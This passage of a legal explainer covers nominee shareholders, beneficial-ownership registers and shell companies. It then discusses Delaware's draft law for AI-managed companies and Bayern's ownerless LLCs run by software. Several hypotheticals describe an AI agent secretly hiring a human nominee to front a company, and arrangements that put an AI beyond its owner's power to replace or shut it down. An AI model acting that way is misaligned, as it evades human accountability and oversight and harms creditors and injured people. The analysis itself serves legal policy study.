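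The ITV companies had mortgaged their shares in the employers, and some of the shares were registered in the name of the lenders' security agent. But the companies had kept the right to tell the agent how to vote, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal decided that this right gave them control. The court also held that the first part of the test covers anyone on the register, even someone who must vote as another person directs. This overruled a 2005 case in which a judge had found that a nominee in this position had no control. David Pollard of Wilberforce Chambers concluded from the decision that two people can control the same shares at once.

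Pollard points out that a bank could become associated with a company merely because the bank's subsidiary holds the company's shares as custodian. The Pensions Regulator is unlikely to order a pure nominee to support a pension scheme, because it must also consider the order reasonable. Other consequences of association apply without this reasonableness test, including the limits on a pension scheme's investments in companies associated with the employer.

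The rules differ partly because they have different purposes. The VAT rule stops companies from qualifying as a group by counting shares they hold for someone else. The Insolvency Act is meant to cover a wide range of people who might benefit from a failing company's deals, whether or not they run it. The Court of Appeal noted that a person could have "control" through a chain of four 35% shareholdings, with an economic stake of only 1.5% in the last company. A finding of control under one of these rules is therefore poor evidence of who makes a company's decisions.

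### The five questions

The table compares Maya's private arrangement with Ana's shares in street name.

| Question | Maya's shares, held by Tom | Ana's shares, held through Cede |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | Tom's | Cede's; Ana's name is only in her broker's accounts |
| Who gives binding instructions? | Maya can bind Tom, but the company acts on Tom's vote | Ana can bind her broker, but the company counts the vote that arrives in Cede's name |
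| Who takes the income and the capital? | Maya, through Tom | Ana, through DTC and her broker |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | Maya, with the transfer form, the power of attorney or a court order, except against an innocent buyer | Ana can enforce her rights against her broker or move to another one, but Cede normally keeps the title |
| Who answers for the debts? | Neither owes the company's debts; Tom owes any unpaid part of the share price and can recover it from Maya, who pays the tax on dividends | Neither Ana nor Cede owes the company's debts; Ana pays the tax on dividends |

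## Concealed owners and the search for the person in control

The documents that protect Maya when Tom holds her shares can also help someone run a company in secret. Most nominee arrangements are lawful, but some people pay a stranger to appear as a company's director or shareholder to hide their own connection to it. Courts can disregard documents that misrepresent who has which rights, and disclosure laws require many companies to name the human who owns or controls them.

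### How paid nominees hide an owner

*Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes a typical arrangement. A customer buys a shell company, which has little or no business of its own, from a firm that forms companies. The firm also supplies a nominee director, who signs three documents: a promise not to make claims against the customer, a power of attorney that gives the customer control of the company, and an undated resignation letter that the customer can use at any time.

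A nominee does not need to know anything about the business. Leticia Montoya, an employee of the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, was a director of tens of thousands of companies on a salary of $6,000 a year. The firm charged its clients $150 a year for a nominee director. A Canadian nominee received $100 for each of 200 directorships and testified that she only signed papers.

But a nominee director legally has the same powers and duties as any other director, so the customer gives up some control in return for secrecy. After the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, the nominees who had helped him hide embezzled money in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it, against his family's wishes. An undated letter reduces this risk, but a disloyal director can still act before the customer uses it.

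### The mystery-shopping study

To find out how readily firms provide shell companies and company bank accounts, researchers posed as customers and sent 20,079 emails in 2019 and 2020. None of the emails asked for a nominee. Of the 6,244 replies they analysed, 2,871 were refusals. Another 1,919 came from firms willing to help but only with the owner's photo identification or a visit in person, as international rules require. The remaining 1,454 came from firms willing to help without either.

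Nielson and Sharman report that 14% of the willing firms offered nominee services. This is slightly too high, because 75 of the 473 mentions they counted came from firms that refused the business. Without those, the figure is about 12% (398 out of 3,373). The count also includes "local" and "resident" directors, which some countries require. Australia is one of them, which may help explain why nominee services came up so often there (20 mentions for 28 willing replies).

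In some of the emails, the supposed customer insisted on secrecy, came from a country associated with corruption or terrorist financing, or had almost the same name as someone on a US sanctions list. None of these warning signs significantly changed how often firms mentioned nominees. They mentioned them in reply to 1.8% of the emails that insisted on secrecy and 2.0% of comparable emails that did not. Firms therefore seem to offer nominees as a routine extra, although mentions were so rare that the study could have missed a small effect.

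Of the 398 offers, 287 came from firms that asked for the owner's identification. The police could in principle get the owner's name from these firms' files, even though the public could not find it on a register. The firms that made the other 111 offers might have had no record of the owner.

### The company behind the Beirut cargo

In August 2020 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in Beirut's port and killed more than 200 people. Officials had confiscated it from a ship in 2013. An explosives company in Mozambique had ordered it through a British company, Savaro Limited. The UK's public register of people with significant control listed Savaro's owner as Marina Psyllou, who was also its director and worked for a company-services firm in Cyprus. In January 2021 she told journalists that she was acting for someone else.

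Naming a nominee in place of the real owner breaks UK law, according to Nielson and Sharman, but the authorities rarely enforced this rule and could not easily apply it to a firm in Cyprus. An international evaluation had described the UK's risks from nominee shareholders as "largely mitigated". Nielson and Sharman think the evaluators had in mind British nominees acting for British owners.

### When a court disregards the documents

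An English court can disregard a document that is a sham. Lord Justice Diplock gave the standard definition in *Snook v London and West Riding Investments Ltd* (1967). In a sham, the parties sign documents that appear to create certain rights and obligations, but they intend to have different ones and to mislead outsiders or the court. All the parties must share this intention.

The Court of Appeal applied the test in *HM Inspector of Taxes v Hitch & Ors* (2001). The Hitch family owned a farm near Swindon that was ripe for development. Their solicitor, Patrick Taylor, drew up an agreement for a 999-year lease to a Singapore company that he managed. On paper, the family would receive a modest rent and an annuity that might not start for decades. A housebuilder then paid about £9 million for much of the land, and the money went to Taylor's companies.

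If the documents were genuine, the family had no right to draw on this money. Yet Taylor's companies provided houses for Henry Hitch's three daughters and invested in a skiing business at his request, and Taylor took a 10% fee. The tax tribunal inferred that Taylor had secretly agreed to pay out the money as the family wished. Lady Justice Arden held that the tribunal was entitled to treat him as merely the family's "agent and banker", which would make his companies the family's nominees.

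Arden also explained that an artificial or uncommercial agreement is not a sham if the parties intend it to bind them. Most nominee arrangements are therefore not shams. Tom and Maya intend Tom to hold the shares for Maya, and their declaration of trust records that intention. If they also signed a false contract stating that Tom had bought the shares for himself, a court could disregard it.

The doctrine helps only someone who already suspects a hidden arrangement and can find evidence of it. The Revenue could point to the daughters' houses, but someone investigating Savaro had only a nominee's name.

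### Rules that require a human name

Disclosure laws make the company identify its owner before anyone suspects wrongdoing. In the UK, a person has significant control if they hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions (Companies House, *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)*, 2026). A retired relative who still approves a family company's major decisions can qualify without owning any shares.

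Shares that a nominee holds count as the investor's for this purpose. If Maya's 100 shares are a third of the company, the company must report her as a person with significant control, even though its register of members lists only Tom.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tightened its international standard on nominees in March 2022. A country can require nominees to disclose their status and the identity of the "nominator" who instructs them. It can instead license professional nominees and have them report the nominator to the authorities, or ban nominees altogether. Whoever checks a company's ownership must identify the human for whom the nominee is ultimately acting.

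The FATF also tells banks that, when a company's ownership is unclear, they should look first for a human with a controlling share, then for one who controls the company in some other way. If they find neither, they should record a senior manager. EU law has the same fallback. The existing EU directive treats a holding of more than 25% as a sign of ownership, and a new regulation, due to apply from July 2027, changes this to 25% or more.

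A company with four equal shareholders therefore has four beneficial owners under the new EU rule, but none of them meets the UK's test for shares. With five equal shareholders, nobody reaches either threshold. If none of the five has control in another way, a company in the EU will have to explain that it has no beneficial owner and give its senior managers' details instead, while a UK company only has to state that it has no person with significant control.

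### The rules in late 2026

On 18 November 2025, the UK began requiring directors and people with significant control to verify their identities. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had completed the process a year later. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) gives a more precise figure, 88.1% on 11 November. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

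These figures measure how many companies have passed the identity checks, and a company can pass them while reporting the wrong owner. A check on Psyllou would have confirmed who she was, but not whether she owned Savaro. The law firm Morr & Co warns in Chambers' *What happens when the company register does not tell the full story?* that verification does not necessarily resolve disputes over who has the beneficial interest in shares.

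The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, from January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still have to report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, and they do not have to report owners who are US persons.

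In August 2026 the U.S. Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that FinCEN would delete the data it already held on US persons (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury argued that the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it would not compromise national security.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, arguing that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the Act by exempting 99.9% of businesses, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that the exemptions remain in force during the case, but domestic reporting could return if the states win. The Act itself remains law, and the Supreme Court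 declined that month to hear two challenges to it, as MLex reported in *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

American banks must still ask most company customers to name anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one human who manages it. FinCEN plans to revise this rule too.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022. EU law now limits access to the authorities, businesses that must check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime.

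### How well registers work

In the mystery-shopping study, firms in countries with ownership registers mentioned nominees in reply to 3.2% of emails, compared with 1.8% elsewhere. Registers may push customers towards nominees, or countries where nominees were already common may have been more likely to set up registers. Nielson and Sharman could not tell which explanation was right.

Some firms explained how to get around the rules. One in Hong Kong suggested using a British Virgin Islands company as the shareholder to hide the owner's details. A firm in Vanuatu offered a "nominee beneficial owner" who would pose as the owner to the bank, for $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the account. These offers predate the FATF's 2022 changes and the UK's identity checks, so they are weak evidence of how well the current rules work.

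New Zealand had more success by making directors easier to hold responsible. After a scandal over an arms shipment, it required every company to have a human director living locally and set up a 17-member enforcement team. When Nielson and Sharman formed a company there in 2018, local firms would not supply a nominee director because of the liability. According to their report, international criminals seem to have relied much less on the country's shell companies after the reforms, even though the changes affected less than 1% of registered companies.

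### Who owns a company that an AI system runs?

Disclosure rules assume that a thorough search will lead to a human. In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, considered what would happen if the search did not find one.

Knobel sees little new in a person using AI to forge identities or register companies in bulk, because a human still gives the orders. He takes the same view of software that follows a fixed rule, such as buying gold below one price and selling it above another, because whoever chose the rule can still count as the person in control.

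He compares a company without human owners to circular ownership, which has existed for years. Suppose John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, and no human appears in the chain of ownership. But John still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the main decisions, so an investigator can identify him as the beneficial owner. If an AI system did all these things instead, the investigator would trace control to software.

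Knobel finds it harder to say who owns a company whose founder leaves every decision to an AI system that even its developers cannot predict. He argues that such a founder has no real control, though the law might still rely on the founder's shares. The UK rules would do so, since anyone with more than 25% of the shares counts as a person with significant control, whether or not they make decisions. But the founder has probably not lost control if they can still switch the system off or dismiss the directors. Shareholders cannot predict everything human managers do either.

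The hardest case is an AI system that sets up companies by itself after someone asks it to make money. That person may own no part of them. Knobel would therefore extend the definition of a beneficial owner to any human who benefits, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. To apply this test, registries might need information about a company's bank accounts, assets and payments.

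This would work as long as a human takes the profits, but it would identify nobody if the AI system spent all the company's income on computing power and new projects. It would also need a limit, because the manager who earns £120 a month for looking after C's flat benefits from the flat but is plainly not its owner.

### An AI agent that hires a nominee

Knobel develops a more detailed scenario in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in ACAMS Today for anti-money-laundering specialists. Someone asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to test its design by selling the shoes, which requires a company and a bank account. It could forge a passport, buy a ready-made company or remotely hire a human to register one in person. Knobel suggests that "humanless companies" may already exist, unnoticed because few countries have public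 ownership registers, but he does not identify any.

Suppose an AI agent pays Sam £500 to become the sole shareholder and director of a UK company, then emails him instructions. Sam passes the identity check under his own name. He looks like a nominee, but under the FATF's definition only an individual or a legal person can be a nominator, and an AI agent is currently neither. The company would probably report Sam as the person with significant control because he holds all its shares, even though the agent makes all the decisions. UK law on "shadow directors" has a similar gap because it covers only a person whose instructions the directors usually follow.

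That report would be wrong if another human were using the agent to control Sam. Investigators would need to find out who paid for the agent's computing, who could stop it and who received the company's money. The person who asked only for a shoe design might not be any of these people.

Even if no human gives the orders, the company may still have to name a human under the rules. A company in the EU with no beneficial owner would report the details of its senior managers. A UK company could report that it had no person with significant control but would still need at least one human director. The authorities would then have someone to question and perhaps penalise, although that person might know almost nothing about the business. The sham doctrine would add little, because a court would first have to accept that an AI agent could be a party to an agreement with Sam.

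Knobel proposes requiring at least one human in every company. Officials or a licensed professional would confirm that person's identity when the company was formed and whenever its ownership changed. The person would be liable if no other human could be held responsible, and Knobel also suggests requiring them to live in the country. New Zealand's experience supports making a local human liable, but only if the rule is properly enforced. Otherwise an AI agent could satisfy it by paying someone to do what Leticia Montoya did.

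### The five questions

The table compares a company whose human owner hides behind a nominee with Sam's company, assuming that no human stands behind the AI agent.

| Question | Concealed human owner | AI agent that hired Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The nominee's | Sam's |
| Who gives binding instructions? | The owner, usually through a power of attorney, although outsiders can rely on the director's signature | Nobody except Sam; the agent's instructions work only as long as he follows them |
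| Who takes the income and the capital? | The owner | The agent decides where the money goes, but any legal right to dividends is probably Sam's |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | The owner, with the undated letter or in court, at the risk of exposure | Probably nobody; the agent can stop paying Sam but cannot sue him under current law |
| Who answers for the debts? | The company, and the nominee for any breach of a director's duties, if the authorities can reach them | The company, and Sam for any breach of his duties |

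## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

The AI agent that hired Sam needed his signature because the law gave it no position of its own. Delaware officials have proposed a type of company that an AI agent would manage openly, on behalf of an owner named in a public filing. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, calls this entity an artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

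The bill has one part containing the rules for AICs and another setting up a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary programme in which state officials choose who may form an AIC and then supervise the results. The AIC rules are "subject in all respects" to the sandbox rules, which contain most of the strongest checks on an AIC.

### Andon Market

A business can already let software make its decisions without a new law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

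Luna has no legal standing in any of this. It cannot own the stock or take a lease in its own right, so some human or company has to do so and must answer to the suppliers and staff. Luna's position is like that of the manager of C's flat, who makes nearly every decision but only for as long as the owner allows it. (The flat's manager at least earns a fee.)

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks AI could already raise money or buy companies. But she said it probably could not start an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) because of the "human touches" built into the process, GovTech reported. An AIC would recognise an AI agent as the company's manager, but not as its owner. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving an agent "its own legal entity", which is misleading because the company would belong to someone else.

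Andon Market might not qualify for the sandbox. An AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. Read literally, the definition excludes a shop that sells to ordinary customers. The drafters may not have intended this, since they also require each AIC to tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

### What the owner gets

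Suppose Nadia owns a Delaware LLC, Nadia Holdings, which forms an AIC to sell office furniture to businesses. Nadia Holdings is the AIC's member, or owner, and an AIC can have only one. The company rules would allow a human to be the member, but the sandbox is open only to entities formed under Delaware law, so Nadia has to own her AIC through another company.

Nadia Holdings chooses the AI agent that will manage the AIC. Under section 81-301, the agent runs the business and must keep a signed record of everything it does. If the AIC loses its manager, Nadia Holdings must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days.

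Only the member can receive the profits, because the draft defines a distribution as a transfer of property from the AIC to its member. The agent has no power to pay one to itself or to another AI system. Under section 81-406, either the agent or the member can decide to make a distribution, as long as the AIC keeps enough capital. If the AIC has $180,000 in cash, owes $40,000 and must keep at least $50,000, it can distribute a little under $90,000, provided the rest is enough to run the business. If the agent plans to spend the money on computing power instead, Nadia Holdings, as the member, can order the distribution.

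Nadia Holdings can also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". Under section 81-601, it can dissolve the AIC at any time, pay its debts and keep what is left. An AIC must close if it has no member, for example after its member goes bankrupt, so the draft does not allow a company without an owner.

The agent also cannot start a lawsuit, because section 81-702 allows only the member to bring a claim in the company's name. If a customer refuses to pay for $20,000 worth of desks, the agent can send reminders, but Nadia Holdings has to sue. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, nevertheless told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, also write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction".

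In return, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care (section 81-405). These resemble a trustee's duties, although the member also takes the profits. The agent owes no equivalent duties and only has to follow the Act and the operating agreement, the company's internal contract. The member's duties would be hard to enforce because Nadia Holdings would have to sue itself on the AIC's behalf, unless a later owner brought the suit.

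Nadia Holdings has far more than bare title. It keeps the profits and can change the manager or close the business, whereas Tom had no right to the dividends on Maya's shares and had to vote as she asked. The AI agent has extensive day-to-day control, but legally it is closer to a hired manager than to Maya.

### What the owner could sign away

The operating agreement can change many of these rules. Section 81-205 lets the agreement set "the rights and duties of the member", then lists the terms it may not vary. The list includes two of the four grounds for dissolution, the loss of the member and a court order, but not the member's own decision to dissolve.

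A court would normally infer that the parties can change whatever is not on the list. Nadia Holdings could therefore probably promise never to dissolve the AIC, and could probably also give up its right to order distributions and leave that decision to the agent.

The member's power to change the AI agent looks safer, because section 81-205 gives it priority over the operating agreement, but the agreement might still restrict it. The agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and the member must amend the agreement before making any change that would make the summary incorrect. The agreement also sets the conditions for amending it. If Nadia Holdings signed an agreement that named the exact model and version and required the agent's consent to any amendment, almost any change to the agent would need the agent's own approval.

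A court might not accept this arrangement, because another section provides that an operating agreement may be amended "at any time" and because it is doubtful whether an AI system can give legal consent. An agreement that required the consent of a human third party would avoid the second problem.

The draft defines the manager as the agent that the member "has designated", and a power to appoint usually implies a power to replace the appointee. But the draft has no clause on dismissing a manager, so an operating agreement might be able to rule dismissal out. The agreement cannot shift control from the manager to the member, because section 81-301 is on the protected list. Nadia Holdings therefore probably could not reserve the right to approve every contract.

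If Nadia Holdings gave up all of these powers, it would have something close to bare title. It would still be the registered owner, have to fund the AIC, and receive whatever remained if a court closed the business. It would receive nothing before then unless the agent chose to pay it.

The agent, however, could not enforce Nadia Holdings' promises. The operating agreement binds the AI agent, but under the draft only the company and its member can enforce it, and only the member can sue for the company. If Nadia Holdings dissolved the AIC in breach of the agreement, the agent could not take it to court. The agent would depend on Nadia Holdings' honour, as Robert depended on his feoffees' in the 1330s.

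A human could be in a stronger position than the agent. An investor might lend Nadia Holdings $500,000 in return for a separate promise not to dissolve the AIC or alter its manager, and could sue if Nadia Holdings broke that promise. The gaps in section 81-205 are therefore more useful to a human who wants to control the company from behind its owner than to an AI system.

| Question | Default rules | If the member gives up all it can |
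|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The AIC owns the assets, and Nadia Holdings is its registered member | The same |
| Who gives binding instructions? | The AI agent runs the business, but Nadia Holdings can alter the agent or close the company | The AI agent, as long as Nadia Holdings keeps its promises |
| Who takes the income and the capital? | Nadia Holdings | Nadia Holdings, but only when the agent decides to pay it or the company closes |
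| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | Nadia Holdings can sue for the AIC; creditors and state officials can ask a court to close it | The same; the agent cannot sue |
| Who answers for the debts? | The AIC, although Nadia Holdings must keep it adequately capitalized | The same |

### What the sandbox adds

Inside the sandbox, an owner could not hand over this much control so easily. Each applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate its AI agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials withdraw permission. It must also describe its emergency measures. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, decides whether the applicant's plan for monitoring and stopping the test is good enough.

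A test can last up to 24 months. During that time the Secretary of State, who runs the programme, can inspect the participant's records. She can also suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is doing, or about to do, something unlawful, outside its approved plan or harmful to the state's interests. The participant can appeal to the committee, which she chairs, but not to a court.

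The sworn statement protects the state's power to stop the agent more than it protects the owner's. Nadia Holdings could truthfully swear that it can switch the agent off, even after promising someone that it would do so only on official orders. But the sandbox rules also let a participant leave voluntarily, and because these rules override the company rules, an operating agreement probably could not take that right away.

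These protections would be temporary, since the sandbox would run for 30 months and the whole Act would expire 36 months after it became law. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the company rules permanent if the tests go well, Spotlight Delaware reported. If lawmakers kept those rules without the sandbox rules, the law would no longer include the sworn ability to terminate the agent, the Secretary's power to suspend participants or the right to leave.

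Two short amendments would deal with most of the problem. Lawmakers could add the member's power to dissolve the company to the list of rules that an operating agreement cannot vary. They could also state that the member may replace the AI agent at any time, whatever the agreement provides.

### Who stands behind the member

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity called an "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. One purpose of an A-corp is to connect an AI system's actions to identifiable humans, which Delaware's draft would do only in part.

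An AIC's certificate of formation, the public document that creates it, must name its member and state that an AI agent manages the business. It may include only a short list of required items, so it could not identify the agent, and it would name Nadia Holdings but not Nadia.

The sandbox application might not reveal her either. The draft requires an applicant to provide its contact details, a human point of contact, and any convictions or regulatory action involving it or its "key personnel", but not to say who owns it. The committee may ask for more information. The AIC must also give its registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for it, the name of a human who acts for the member. That person could be an employee or a paid nominee.

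Nadia Holdings would not have to name Nadia to the federal government, because FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Journalists could not identify her by requesting the application, because the draft exempts sandbox records from the state's freedom of information law.

Under the draft, a member selling an AIC must transfer its whole interest to an eligible owner and put the new owner's name on the certificate, or the transfer is void. These rules do not cover a sale of the member itself. If Nadia sold Nadia Holdings, the AIC would keep the same registered member, but a different person would be in control.

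An AI agent could exploit this gap in the same way a human could. It could pay Sam to become the sole owner of Nadia Holdings, then send him instructions. The AIC would appear to have a respectable Delaware owner, while one AI system managed the company and another told Sam what to do. As with his UK company, Sam could ignore the instructions. The committee could reduce the risk by asking every applicant to identify the humans who own or control it, and to report any change.

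### The dispute over owners' liability

Public criticism of the draft has focused on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Under section 81-303, an AIC's debts are its own. As long as the AIC is adequately capitalized, the member is also protected from claims that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent. The protection does not apply if the member uses the AIC to commit fraud or willfully violate the law. The member is also liable if it allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

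The exception for willful violations also covers cases in which the person should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. Careless owners, as well as dishonest ones, could therefore lose the protection.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning autonomous companies would not work. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach if the United States offers these companies no legal home. A registered company with its own money would give injured people someone to sue, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Both writers have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership developing it.

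Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, believes nobody is currently clearly accountable when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. The state also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of entity as "a huge benefit" to the state. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000.

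James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he is concerned that putting AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful acts. He asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's role in the plan. In the title of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he also criticises a "lack of transparency".

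Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection too generous and thought its supporters had not justified it well enough. In *Alternative Entities*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

Callahan's argument is weaker than it first appears, because the draft would not need to block claims based on agency if they had no chance of succeeding today. A person harmed by an AI agent can already try to hold whoever uses it responsible, and the draft would block some of those claims. But the critics can overstate how much would change. Nadia could already run an AI agent through an ordinary Delaware LLC, which would shield her from most of its debts without requiring any minimum capital.

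How much money an AIC must hold is therefore central to the dispute. To be adequately capitalized, it must be able to pay its debts on time, have enough capital for its type of business, and have assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount. It must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set this minimum, and the draft does not suggest a figure.

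Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and Nadia's AIC has $120,000 in cash and no debts. Its AI agent sends a customer the wrong assembly instructions, the shelving collapses, and a court awards the injured people $5 million. If $120,000 was enough capital for a furniture seller, Nadia Holdings is not liable merely because it owns the AIC. The injured people might then recover only $120,000, or 2.4% of the award.

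Section 81-402 points to a very different result. It requires the member to add whatever capital is necessary "to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the next section lets a creditor enforce this duty. With a $5 million debt, the AIC would need assets of more than $5.05 million. Nadia Holdings would have to contribute over $4.93 million, so its limited liability would give it almost no protection.

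The two rules are difficult to reconcile. Section 81-303 supports the lower figure, because it protects the member from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Zeberkiewicz also compares the protection to that of any LLC. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez acknowledge an exception for a member that fails to capitalize the company, and a creditor's right to enforce contributions would be of little use if it never covered a large loss. Jenkins reports that another legal blogger, Ann Lipton, questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection its supporters intend. The conflict between these sections is one reason to doubt that it would.

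The injured people might not collect even the higher figure, because Nadia Holdings is also an LLC and cannot pay $4.93 million if it owns nothing except the AIC. They normally could not collect from Nadia's personal savings. The sandbox application requires proof that the applicant is adequately capitalized, but the draft does not clearly require the member to stay adequately capitalized afterwards.

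Thin funding is a particular problem when an AIC does dangerous work, and the draft allows an AIC to have any lawful purpose except banking. When asked whether an AIC could operate a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz answered "fair enough", but said he did not believe a company would do this in the real world. The committee could reject such an application, and the capital rules require more money for a riskier business. Compulsory insurance would protect injured people better than a fixed capital minimum, but the draft allows an AIC to buy insurance without requiring it.

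### Where the bill stands

Governor Meyer supported the idea before the draft appeared. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox project.

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly by 19 November. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, expects lawmakers to consider it in 2027 at the earliest. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

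Comer has warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, and Meyer's office said in October that it was reviewing his letter. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Comer will then lose the committee chair, and his successor will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

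## Companies with no human owner

Delaware's draft would close an AI-managed company that lost its only owner. Twelve years earlier, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that American company law might already let a company carry on without an owner. He began by noting that a program that can receive and spend bitcoins needs no bank account, so it could charge customers, pay for its own computing and run a small business by itself.

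But the program could not own a vending machine or sign a lease, because it is not a legal person. Bayern proposed putting it in charge of an LLC, which is a legal person, and then removing the LLC's owner. Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless company in 1986, a corporation that bought back all its own shares.

### How a founder could leave a company without an owner

Suppose Priya wants a program to run a vending machine business indefinitely. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member, in a state that has adopted the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. She transfers ten machines and $50,000 in digital currency to the LLC, which now has legal title to both.

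Next she signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow the program's decisions. The program will set the prices, order the stock and pay people to fill the machines.

The agreement also has to override the model law's rule that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern noticed that this rule is not on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Priya's agreement therefore provides that the company will continue without members.

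Finally, she withdraws, leaving the company with no members. It can still own property, make contracts and hire a lawyer to sue for it, even if she owned it for only an afternoon. If the machines bring in $6,000 a month and cost $5,000 to run, the remaining $1,000 stays in the company because it has no member to receive the money. The program can buy more machines or cut its prices. Bayern compares a business like this to a nonprofit organisation that needs very little human oversight.

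Only one state would have to allow this, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. An LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongdoing. If Priya carelessly launched a dangerous system and a machine injured a customer, the customer could still sue her.

### Whether a court would accept it

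Bayern called his analysis exploratory and admitted that the 90-day rule's absence from the list might be an oversight. His example of an ordinary memberless LLC is a family company whose last member dies, leaving the children 30 days to decide whether to join. A judge could reasonably conclude that the drafters wanted to allow short gaps like this one, not permanent ones. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) considers Bayern's reading questionable and cites Matthew Scherer, who argued that both New York law and the uniform act allow an LLC to exist without members only briefly.

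In a 2015 article, Bayern avoided the gap by using two companies. Priya would form both with identical agreements that put the program in control. She would make each company a member of the other, then withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, so the 90 days would never start. LoPucki accepts that this version could work under the statutes. The arrangement resembles the circular ownership that Knobel described, except that no human like John makes the decisions.

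A court might still refuse to recognise the arrangement. A is supposed to make decisions as B's member, but A can act only through B or the program. American law normally treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it, but the only possible users here are two companies that cannot decide anything without it. A judge could find that neither company has anyone able to act for it and order both to close. Some states ban legal personhood for AI, which might give the judge another reason, although the legal persons here would be the LLCs, not the program.

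The companies would also need human help. LoPucki points out that they could pay people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, and none of these people would have to be owners. But an American bank would usually ask for the name of a human manager. An employee could give their own name, as Sam might for his AI agent, but the bank could close the account if it learned that the employee wasn't really the manager.

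Nobody is publicly known to have set up either version, and no court appears to have ruled on one, so Bayern's reading of the statutes remains untested.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program controls it, makes the company's decisions without human participation, and can no longer be modified by its creator. Nadia's company in Delaware would not qualify under the default rules, because its owner could retrain or replace the AI agent.

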